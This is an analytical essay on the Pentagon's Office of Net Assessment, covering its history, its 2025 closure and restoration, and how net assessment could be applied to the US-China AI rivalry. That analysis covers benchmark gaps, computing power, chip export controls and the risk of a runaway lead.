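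Desch accuses Marshall of consistently pushing his insights "to their most hawkish extremes." In effect, he is accusing Marshall of threat inflation, or making a danger look greater than the evidence supports. He notes that Marshall advised the Gaither Committee, which warned about Soviet missiles in 1957, and contributed to Team B. He also thinks Marshall's preoccupation with China and high-tech war led him to ignore terrorism before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

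Some of this criticism is unfair. Marshall's job was to study long rivalries between countries, and the government had other offices for tracking terrorists. Desch also says Marshall wrongly believed that the Soviet Union used its military resources more efficiently than the United States. Marshall may have believed this in the early 1970s, but by 1975 he was arguing that Soviet weapons cost far more than the CIA thought, which implies that the Soviet Union was less efficient.

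There is also evidence that the office could calm fears about foreign threats. According to *The Last Warrior*, Marshall challenged exaggerated worst-case assessments of the Warsaw Pact and expected an easy victory over Iraq in 1991, when many Americans feared heavy losses. He had learned from interviews with Soviet émigrés that the Red Army had deep ethnic divisions. Desch finds this inconsistent and asks why Marshall wanted such an intense competition with a country he knew to be weak. A competitive strategist would see no contradiction, because a rival's weakness makes competing worthwhile.

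Others sometimes presented the office's studies as more alarming than they were. In 2003 Marshall commissioned two consultants, Peter Schwartz and Doug Randall, to imagine how abrupt climate change might affect national security. They chose an extreme scenario in which a change in ocean currents quickly made northern Europe much colder, and they said it was not the most likely outcome. In 2004 the Observer, a British newspaper, nevertheless treated the scenario as a prediction, saying that a secret Pentagon report warned President Bush that climate change would destroy the world.

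### What could settle the argument

Some of the office's defenders had financial ties to it. Desch reports that Krepinevich and Watts's think tank got almost $3 million a year from the office, about 40 percent of the think tank's budget. Mahnken, another former member of Marshall's staff, later became the think tank's president. These ties don't make the defenders wrong. Desch himself favors a more restrained foreign policy and has had to judge the office mostly from the outside.

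By his count, the office had produced roughly 25 full net assessments by 2014, and the government had declassified only the one from 1992. If the older ones were released, historians could list every prediction clear enough to check, including the forgotten ones, and compare them with events and with what the CIA was predicting at the time.

They could also look at the direction of the errors. Suppose the assessments contain 100 checkable predictions about rivals and 30 are wrong. If the office had no bias, about 15 of the errors should overstate the threat and 15 understate it. The chance of at least 24 overstating it would be about 1 in 1,400. That figure assumes the errors are independent, which they might not be, just as Wohlstetter's were not. Even so, such a tally would be better evidence than the testimony of admirers and opponents.

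A good score would not show that the office influenced decisions. Desch checked the memoirs of the defense secretaries whom Marshall served and found that only two mention him, one of them in passing. To judge the office's influence, historians would need the secretaries' papers, which might show whether anyone bought different weapons or changed a plan because of an assessment.

### Closure and restoration

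Republican anger at the office grew out of its contracts. Adam Lovinger, one of its analysts, complained in 2016 about its payments to outside researchers, and later lost his security clearance. The office had awarded about $1 million in contracts to Stefan Halper, an American scholar at Cambridge. News organizations later identified him as an FBI informant in the investigation of Russia's ties to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that the office had not kept enough records to show that Halper had done all his work as required.

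Some of the office's other contracts were odd. In a 2008 study the office funded, researchers watched videos of Vladimir Putin and speculated from his movements that he had Asperger's syndrome. Net assessment includes trying to understand how a rival leader thinks, but this was a poor way to do it. The Pentagon said the study never reached the defense secretary.

Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, had investigated the office's contracts for years. On February 7, 2025, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to question whether the office was still necessary. Breaking Defense reports that he asked for its net assessments since 2007 and a decade of contract records, and accused it of "financial waste." He later claimed closing it would save more than $20 million a year, according to The Independent.

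Hegseth ordered the closure on March 13. His memorandum reassigned the civilian staff within the department, returned the military officers to their services, and ended the office's contracts. It also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office to suit Hegseth's priorities. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, promised a new version "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities," as Bertuca (2025) reported in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*.

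The official explanation was efficiency. The RSIS commentary argues that politics was at least part of the reason, citing a Pentagon social media post the next day that accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax." Both explanations may be true, because the office had kept poor records and those records concerned a man whom the president's supporters particularly disliked.

The 30 days ended in April. On October 24, 2025, The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it, with a smaller budget.

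Official documents do not make the restored office's position clear. In August 2026, the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office still listed the director's job among the department's disestablished positions. Its list ends with James Baker, who left on the day of the closure order, and omits the restoration. The restored office may have a head whose job is too junior for the list, or the list may be out of date. The list does not show who runs the office or whether that person reports to the secretary, as Marshall and Baker did.

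The budget is not much clearer. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a commercial summary of one research account, lists $2.9 million for 2025 and a request for $3.5 million for 2026. The Pentagon released that request in June 2025, when the office was officially closed. The account had covered only part of the old office's spending, so total spending could still fall even though this request was larger. The request included plans for a study of how advances in biology might change warfare.

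### Independence and a long horizon

Marshall told his staff that they were there "to inform, not to please." He sent assessments straight to senior leaders so that officials in between could not soften them. This direct access was never entirely secure. In 1985 the office reported to the under secretary for policy instead of the secretary. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Propose Bill to Prevent Pentagon from Moving Office of Net Assessment* describes a later plan to put it under the same official. Mac Thornberry, a senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, proposed a law to stop the move.

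The reporting line matters because an under secretary for policy helps write the strategy that a net assessment might criticize. But it does not guarantee independence, since a secretary who dislikes the findings can close the office, and Hegseth needed only a memorandum to do so. RSIS worries that analysts who have seen this happen will fit their conclusions to the president's preferences. Hegseth's promise to align the new office with his priorities partly supports that worry, though every secretary has wanted the office to be useful.

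An independent office also needs enough people. In 2025 the Pentagon made large cuts to the staff of its weapons-testing office, which checks whether new systems work and often annoys the services that want to buy them. The office kept its formal duties, but GAO (2026), the congressional watchdog, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs.

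Long-range work is easy to postpone because nobody will notice for years if it is late. When Ashton Carter chose Baker to succeed Marshall in 2015, he reportedly wanted more attention to near-term threats as well as the usual long-range studies. A secretary who serves for two or three years has good reason to want help with this year's crisis, but a staff of a dozen analysts who provide that help will have less time to study the 2040s.

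Marshall's long tenure protected the office from some of these pressures. He could start a study under one president and finish it under another, and he remembered what earlier secretaries had asked. But because he stayed for four decades, the office also depended heavily on his interests and on a circle of people he had trained. A fixed term for the director and regular reviews by outsiders with access to the classified work would reduce that dependence, with some loss of continuity.

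Better records would also have helped, because the people who receive a 25-year forecast will almost certainly have left before anyone can check it. Even the office that organized *Asia 2025* was closed for seven months of 2025. If the office had to write down its main predictions and publish them after 25 years, a later secretary could see whether the work was any good.

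## Applying net assessment to rival AI programs

Outsiders can check claims about AI much sooner than they could check the office's 25-year forecasts, because companies release new models every few weeks and anyone can test most of them. Published estimates of China's position still vary widely. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, published in the state newspaper China Daily on October 9, 2026, put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models at around 3 percent, the smallest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

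Both claims can be true, because one measures scores and the other measures time. But neither would help a general who wants to know what Chinese AI could do in a war, or a trade official who wants to know whose products other countries will use. A net assessor would first decide which of these questions to answer.

### Choosing the contest

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official from 2021 to 2023, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the rivalry consists of separate contests over advanced models, computing power, technical standards and machines such as robots, with no single finish line. A lead in one contest does not automatically carry over to the others, and he thinks the most plausible outcome is that each country leads in some of them.

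The United States leads in frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

Which country leads in diffusion, the spread of AI into actual use, depends on what an analyst counts. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chan (2026) also reported that the Chinese company Unitree had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in a year. But downloads are free, and a developer may try a model without continuing to use it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about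 a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

Analysts at the bank JPMorganChase describe the American and Chinese approaches to AI as two bets. American companies are spending heavily to have the best models, while China is putting more effort into getting cheap, adequate ones used everywhere. Kahl thinks the difference in quality is already small for many everyday jobs, such as translation and routine coding. If so, China could win many customers without ever matching the best American models.

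Military use is harder to judge. The United States has more recent experience. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States hit more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to help choose them and plan the strikes. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) describes a September 2025 parade where China displayed aerial and underwater drones, robotic ground vehicles, and jets designed to fly themselves alongside piloted aircraft. A parade is weak evidence of what the equipment can do. China's expected output of about a million attack drones in a year is stronger evidence, at least of quantity.

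Even military use is too broad for one assessment. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues at RAND (2026) divided it into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. The second bears on James Holmes's argument that submarines give the United States a lasting advantage. Software that picks out a submarine's faint noise would help China hunt American submarines, and similar software would help American analysts find Chinese missile trucks. Comparing the two countries' best chatbots would not show which side would lose more from better detection.

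### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 it also reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been about four months behind closed ones since January. The two figures compare different groups of models over different periods, so they don't show that China had nearly halved the gap, even though the best open models are mostly Chinese. Four months was also already the bottom of the earlier range.

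Scores are also hard to convert into months. Epoch put the four-month gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released eight months earlier, had scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five or eight months behind, depending on which of the two models it is compared with.

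These scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159. Its best estimate for GPT-5.5 is 158, with a range that goes up to 166. A worst-case analyst could conclude that China had caught up by comparing the top of Kimi K2.6's range with the best estimate for GPT-5.5 rather than the top of its range.

Percentages have a different problem because they depend on where the scale starts. Kimi K2.6 scored 6.6 points, or about 4 percent, below GPT-5.5. But GPT-4 had already scored 126 in March 2023. Measured from that score, the gap was about a fifth of the progress that American companies had made in three years.

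*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, shrank from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent for a year. Such gaps tend to shrink when a test becomes too easy. If one model answers 97 percent correctly and another 94 percent, the gap is only 3 percent, although the second makes twice as many mistakes.

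The subject of the test also matters. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking and related tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch's figure for a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The two sets of tests differ and their ranges overlap, so the results do not show that China has started to fall further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

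Companies can also choose tests that flatter their models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 tests. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). The Decoder reports that British and American government testers then jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. Counting the 35 tests equally produces a weighted score like those the US Army once used for divisions, except that every weight is one.

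Private tests, whose questions companies have not seen, may be fairer. *How far behind are open models?* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate the gap somewhat, because the testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies whose software sometimes has bugs.

All these figures leave out unreleased models. Carlos Perez, the security expert who warned about hidden Chinese models, was right that outsiders cannot be sure how good those models are. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the American lead. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that China's best public models are five to nine months behind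 in general ability. Counting unreleased models would probably widen the gap.

### From chips to working systems

By Kahl's figures, American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. ChinaTalk uses an estimate from IFP, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. IFP calculated that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but it thinks Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead through distillation, or training a model on the output of a better one.

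A ratio of 16 to 1 in computing power is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth a little over three months, and a ratio of 7 to 1 is worth about nine months. The choice between two reasonable measures of computing power therefore changes the expected lead by four months, which is most of the gap that Epoch measures.

Matching a leading model months later also takes much less computing power than training it first. By Epoch's rough estimates, xAI used about 86 times as much computing power to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher six months later. Epoch calls the Grok figure speculative, but the gap would still be large if that figure were several times too high. China could therefore probably train a secret model as good as last year's American ones with fairly little computing power. A secret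 model that beat today's best would need many more of China's scarce chips, and companies that gave them up would have trouble hiding the effect on their other work.

Chan describes a large effort to end this shortage. Chinese chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and the country's chip manufacturers aim to increase their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers to 100,000 within one or two years. But they cannot buy the best chipmaking machines, which come from the Dutch company ASML, so they have to pass each wafer through older machines several times. This ruins more chips and makes the good ones expensive. The 100,000 wafers are a target, and counting them as output would repeat the mistake of counting the Soviet missiles that American analysts expected to see.

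In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organization, says she thinks Americans often make this sort of mistake about China. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power cannot replace missing chips. Similarly, some Chinese researchers do return home from America, but this is unusual. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

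A net assessor would examine American weaknesses just as closely. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, Chan reports, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much a year as Alibaba. The American total equals roughly 2 percent of the country's annual output, and investors may not keep paying for it if profits disappoint.

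After a company trains a good model, a military still has to put it to use. In simple terms,

lag in use = lag in models + (rival's adoption time − own adoption time)

Suppose China's AI models are seven months behind those of the US, and the US military needs 30 months to get a new model into ordinary units. If the Chinese military needs 36 months, it will field an equivalent model 13 months after the US military does. If it needs only 18, it will field one five months earlier. These adoption times are invented, but the two militaries' real ones could easily differ by a year, which is more than most estimates of the gap between models.

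Both the US military and the Chinese government have trouble using data. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) reported in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* that US military offices often could not share their data or even use it. By some accounts, the military knew more about the forces of possible enemies than about its own. The Chinese government also struggled to combine data from different companies and levels of government.

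For years Chinese military newspapers have complained that some officers cannot judge a situation or decide what to do, and Xi Jinping has removed many of his most senior generals since 2023. Commanders who distrust their officers might adopt AI quickly to compensate, but officers with poor judgment might not notice when the AI misjudges a situation.

### The same facts read two ways

A worst-case analyst and a net assessor could agree on every measurement so far and still disagree about what it means.

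| Fact | Worst-case reading | Net reading |
|---|---|---|
| China's best public models are roughly five to nine months behind. | Secret models have already closed the gap. | Both countries have unreleased models. American companies seem to hold theirs back longer, so the gap may be larger than it looks. |
| Anyone can download many of China's best models. | The Chinese military can use them at once. | It still needs secure computers, good data and trained officers. The US military faces similar delays and might take longer. |
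| American companies have 7 to 16 times as much computing power. | Clever Chinese engineers have made chips unimportant. | China can follow cheaply but would find it expensive to lead or to serve as many users. |
| China aims to make five times as many advanced chips. | It will succeed on schedule, and the chips will match American ones. | Poor machines will waste many chips, but partial success would still ease the shortage. |
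| China is building thousands of humanoid robots. | They are a step toward AI that can do everything, or toward a robot army. | They suit a country that is good at manufacturing. A lead in robots might matter more than a deficit in chatbots. |
| The American lead amounts to months. | Whoever gets there first wins permanently, so no delay is safe. | A lead is decisive only where the rival cannot copy or counter it in time. |

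The worst-case reading depends on three claims all being true: that China has secret models as good as America's, that its military can use them immediately, and that the first country to reach some threshold wins for good. If an analyst gives each claim a one-in-five chance and the claims are independent, the chance that all three are true is less than 1 percent. The claims may not be independent, since a government that had secretly built such a model would probably have prepared its military to use it, but in that case the analyst should look for signs of that preparation.

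The last row is the hardest to settle. A small lead could grow quickly if AI sped up AI research in one country and not the other. If American research went twice as fast for a year, a seven-month lead would become 19 months, measured at the old pace. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology is more skeptical. In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (September 2026), he expects AI to give some decisive advantages but thinks bottlenecks and countermeasures will limit their number. He adds that one side's lead may be too small and brief to produce many. His argument is more persuasive for slow work, such as building ships, than for hacking, which might take an attacker only a few days.

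Net assessment can increase concern as well as reduce it. It makes secret Chinese supermodels look unlikely, but it also draws attention to how quickly China can build drones and robots, and to the possibility that the US military will be slower to use better technology. An official who read only frontier model scores might feel safer than they should.

### What Beijing wants

Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. He thinks they want a practical technology that will improve factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. If he is right, a worst-case analyst has misunderstood China's aims as well as its abilities.

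Official documents give him considerable support. Both the national AI plan of 2017 and the "AI Plus" program aim to bring AI into ordinary industries. The AI Plus guidelines of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI devices and assistants of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected one breakthrough to decide everything would have less reason to set such targets.

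The same documents contain evidence of larger ambitions. The 2017 plan calls for China to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Chinese Politburo told officials to pay attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI." Whether this instruction supports Chan's argument depends on the translation.

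William Hannas and colleagues also interpret China's robots differently from Chan. CSET's *Compete* research page summarizes their December 2025 report as arguing that China wants AI in robots and drones partly for commercial reasons and partly as a path to AGI that does not depend on the large language models Americans favor. Chan sees the same robots as a practical use of AI that suits China's factories. Counting robots cannot settle this disagreement, because a government with either aim would build them.

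Chan's argument also has a weakness, which he partly acknowledges. He attributes China's practical approach to shortages of chips and money as well as to policy. A government that lacks the means to race for AGI may describe its second choice as a preference. In 1960 the Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles, but an analyst who concluded that its leaders did not much want them would have been badly wrong by 1970. If Chinese chips improve, Beijing's interest in AGI may increase.

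How China distributes its scarce chips would be better evidence of its aims than its robots are. A government racing toward AGI would probably concentrate the chips in one or two laboratories and keep the results secret. One that wanted practical uses would spread them among many companies and let those companies give their models away. So far China looks more like the second, with several companies competing and most of them publishing their best models. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds and thinks a government racing toward AGI would allow this 30 percent of the time, while one seeking practical uses would allow it 80 percent of the time. The chance that China's government is seeking practical uses then rises to about 73 percent. The analyst should reconsider if Beijing merges the leading laboratories or tells them to stop publishing.

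### How Beijing sees the balance

Chinese public statements are mostly optimistic. Zhipu's founder told Elon Musk in June 2026 that China would match Anthropic's top model that year (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). The founder has an incentive to impress investors, and China Daily, which reported the remark, has an incentive to please the government, so neither is a good guide to what Chinese leaders say in private.

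Their spending suggests less confidence. Chan compares the effort to make China self-sufficient in chips to the Manhattan Project. He says American restrictions shocked the party and government, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome them. This effort suggests that Chinese leaders greatly fear being cut off, just as Soviet air defenses suggested a deep fear of bombers. It also benefits chip companies and the officials who support them, who would want the money even if the danger faded.

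A Chinese analyst who assumed the worst about the United States would have better evidence than an American who assumed the worst about China. American companies hold back powerful models, and the US military has already used AI to plan strikes in a war. The White House named its AI plan "Winning the Race," and David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month counted. These facts don't prove that Chinese leaders expect an attack, but an American assessor who wants to predict their behavior should work out how the facts look from Beijing.

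Americans may be badly prepared to study Chinese writing on AI. Imbrie and colleagues found in 2020 that Chinese experts closely followed and translated American work on AI, while few American experts did the same for Chinese work. Without translators, American officials are more likely to rely on a few alarming phrases, as Team B did with Soviet military writing.

### What the published assessments leave out

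Each of the best-known public assessments of the AI rivalry is useful for part of what Marshall wanted from a net assessment, but none covers all of it.

Kahl's article is best on the choice of contest. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), took the opposite approach and gave the whole subject a single grade. It called both the rivalry and its direction "contested." The grade summarizes figures such as private investment, which was almost nine times higher in the United States than in China in 2023, and patents and publications, in which the American position was slipping. It doesn't show whether the United States is slightly ahead everywhere or far ahead in some areas and far behind in others.

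SCSP named important uncertainties, such as whether American data centers could get enough electricity, but left out what Chinese leaders want, how they see the balance, and how either military would use AI in a fight. These omissions matter because SCSP also recommends a competitive strategy. Its *Offset X Evolved* (2025) restates a plan to regain American military superiority through better software, networks and teams of people and machines. One aim of the plan was to frustrate the rival's theory of how to win, but the AI assessment doesn't describe China's theory.

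Imbrie and colleagues came closer to Marshall's format by listing American and Chinese strengths and weaknesses side by side. But they organized their comparison mainly around inputs such as chips, data and researchers, so a planner still has to work out what an advantage in data would do in a war over Taiwan. Their doubt that better algorithms would give either country a lasting advantage has held up well, as Chinese laboratories have since stayed within months of American ones. They noted that Huawei could have its chips made in Taiwan, but American restrictions soon prevented this.

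Lohn's report examines how a better AI model could lead to victory, which lists of inputs leave out. He argues that a better model is valuable only if it produces a particular advantage and that advantage produces a victory despite what the opponent does. He describes six theories of victory, including dominance, denial and cooperation, and considers dominance the main American approach so far. His examples come from chess, sports, finance and cybersecurity, so they test his reasoning about AI advantage more than they assess where two particular countries stand.

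CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) mainly contributes scenarios of how AGI would affect the rivalry, without predicting whether or when AGI will arrive. The scenarios are useful for exploring an important uncertainty, but an official would still need to know how likely they are.

The US intelligence agencies also publish an annual threat assessment. It covers foreign threats to the United States, so even an excellent account of Chinese AI in it would be only half of a comparison. Describing the American military's trouble with its own data, or recommending a search for opportunities, is outside its purpose.

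The cost to China of its own AI program also gets little attention. A study modeled on Marshall's work on the Soviet military burden would add up the subsidies, the wasted chips and the projects that local governments gave up to pay for them. These costs would be hard to divide between military and civilian uses, as the CIA found with Soviet factories in Siberia, because the same plant can make chips for the army, a car company and a chatbot.

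### Who could do the whole assessment

The Office of Net Assessment has the most suitable history, but the restored office is small and no longer has the clear access to the secretary that Marshall had. It would also need information from outside the Pentagon. The intelligence agencies know the most about secret Chinese work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that helped test Kimi K3, can measure models from both countries. American companies know how much computing power they have and what their unreleased models can do, but may not want to share bad news with a government that buys from them.

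The National Security Council staff could bring these groups together, as it did in 1973, but it would now have to add the Commerce Department and find a way to get honest answers from companies. The staff is poorly placed to write the assessment itself because it spends most of its time on current crises and works closely with the president. It would be better for the council to order the study and make others cooperate, and for the Office of Net Assessment to write it, with enough staff and protection to report unwelcome findings.

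An assessment team would need people who have built models, people who read Chinese and people who know how armies buy and use equipment. Leaving out any of these groups could cause a serious error, like RAND's overestimate of Soviet bombers in the 1950s. The team would also have to avoid rewriting the assessment whenever a company released a model. Test scores change every few weeks, but a 20-year comparison would depend mostly on chip factories, trained engineers and officers who have learned to question a machine's advice, all of which take years to develop.

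## Why the method may not calm an AI rivalry

Net assessment may not calm a president who has to make a decision about AI this year, or help him make it. The method compares things like chip factories and officer training over 20 years. AI may move too fast for that, and a small lead in it could become permanent. Competitive strategies also exploit a rival's weaknesses, which is itself a hostile act. Much of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Finally, net assessment compares two rivals, while an AI system that escapes its developers could harm both.

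### Speed

Researchers measure AI progress partly by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take to do them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), put the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, models could do tasks about 23 times as long at the end of an 18-month assessment as at the start.

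Faster progress also makes the same delay matter more. If Chinese models are seven months behind and the length of tasks that models can do doubles every seven months, the best American model can do tasks twice as long as the best Chinese model can. If that length doubles every four months, the American model can do tasks 3.4 times as long. An analyst who reported only the seven-month gap each year would miss this difference.

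But task length can't keep doubling every four months for the 20 years that a net assessment might cover. That would be 60 doublings, enough to turn a one-hour task into one lasting nearly 10,000 times the age of the universe. The likely causes of a slowdown are things net assessors already study. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms have historically depended on growing computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital may limit that growth. Even if China increases its output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years, as it hopes to, task length could double three to six times in that period.

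Funding also changes slowly. Local governments provided two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022 (Williams 2025, *Winning the Defining Contest*), and their income from real estate and taxes has been falling. Testing current chatbots would not reveal that problem. Military organizations change slowly too. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, but a new command needs staff, a budget and an agreed way of fighting, and several generations of AI models will probably appear before it has all three.

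The speed of change is therefore a serious objection to long-range assessment mainly in a crisis. Slow-changing factors will largely determine where the two countries stand in 2040, but a confrontation in 2027 could depend on what a model released that month can do. An office could update the fast-changing figures monthly and the rest every few years. It would also have to decide in advance which new figures would change its conclusions, or its readers would treat every release as a turning point.

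### A lead that compounds

President Trump told reporters on November 20, 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to the Epoch Times report *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). SI stands for super intelligence, his administration's name for AI. An official who agrees with him could accept every reassuring estimate in a net assessment and still plan for the worst. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that China gains a permanent, decisive lead and a 99 percent chance of an ordinary setback. If the permanent lead would be 1,000 times as bad as the setback, it would account for about 91 percent of the expected harm.

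This argument needs a way for a small lead to become decisive. The usual candidate is AI that speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for this in terms of algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Let *E* be the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1 percent. Then

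E = a + b × c

where *a* is the direct effect of past progress on further progress, *b* is how much better models speed up research, and *c* is how much better algorithms improve the models. In most industries *a* is well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. Progress speeds itself up, without more people or chips, only if *E* is greater than 1.

A small difference in *E* matters a great deal. If it is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15 percent longer than the last. If it is 1.2, each takes about 13 percent less time, and if the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings in less than four years. In practice some shortage would prevent that, but a country could gain a lot before it did.

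Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. At that rate, productivity doubled over the 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, when it would have needed to triple. But they think the effect is growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The estimate could also be too high or too low, because engineers may misjudge how much the tools help them.

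Analysts might not notice when AI progress starts feeding on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that this could happen before anyone can see progress speeding up. It also finds that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, so the four-month doubling time does not show whether this has started.

Even real compounding might not widen the American lead. In the same model, improvements that organizations share can make research as a whole self-amplifying even when no single organization's research is. Chinese companies publish many of their best models and train some of them on the output of American ones, so both countries would benefit from some of the same acceleration. The leader would pull away only if it kept its improvements to itself. AI might also become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other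 tasks, such as planning a naval campaign. Cunningham and colleagues treat that as a separate question.

On the available evidence, a runaway lead is therefore less likely than Trump's remark implies, but still too likely for an assessor to ignore. Marshall's 1972 advice to weigh dangers by their probability also applies to the dangers a precaution creates. Even a planner who gives a runaway lead most of the weight has to ask how the response would affect other dangers. For example, a faster American program might cut the chance of a Chinese monopoly from 1 percent to 0.5 percent but raise the chance of an equally terrible war or accident from 1 percent to 2 percent. The combined danger would then rise from 2 percent to 2.5 percent.

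In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain how fear of a monopoly could lead to an attack. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. They expect a state that sees a rival close to building overwhelmingly powerful AI to consider sabotage, such as interfering with a model's training or, in the extreme case, bombing a data center. They recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

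They think this threat could keep the peace, because neither side has much reason to try for a monopoly if the other can wreck its most dangerous project. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff. To keep it stable, they recommend agreed steps of escalation, data centers far from cities, and some openness about what happens inside the centers.

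One weakness of the analogy is that a leader can usually tell whether a nuclear missile has been launched, but would have trouble judging whether a rival's training run was a bid for dominance or the next commercial product. A worst-case analyst would assume it was a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is promising because it would slow both countries, though it probably could not stop AI progress permanently. But it warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation, especially if AI companies protected their projects so well against hackers and saboteurs that only missiles could reach them. Better security would keep secrets from China, but it could also remove China's least violent way of stopping a project it feared.

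A careful net assessment could make this worse. An assessor looking for opportunities would list the rival's dependence on a few large data centers, just as an earlier assessor might have listed Polish railway lines. Officials in both countries could see that dependence as a reason to hurry.

### Chip export controls

Competition that stops short of sabotage can also increase fear. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The controls exploit China's weakness in chipmaking.

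Export controls on American chips can serve two aims: delaying Chinese AI (denial) and making China spend heavily on replacements (cost imposition). These aims conflict, because heavy spending is also how China would eventually stop needing American chips. A large Chinese chip program is therefore a sign that the controls are imposing costs, but also that denial will eventually fail.

Chinese executives have acknowledged the delay. Williams quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that his company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Executives don't usually publicize their weaknesses, though Liang may have hoped to get the bans lifted. Despite the bans, DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivaled the best American ones.

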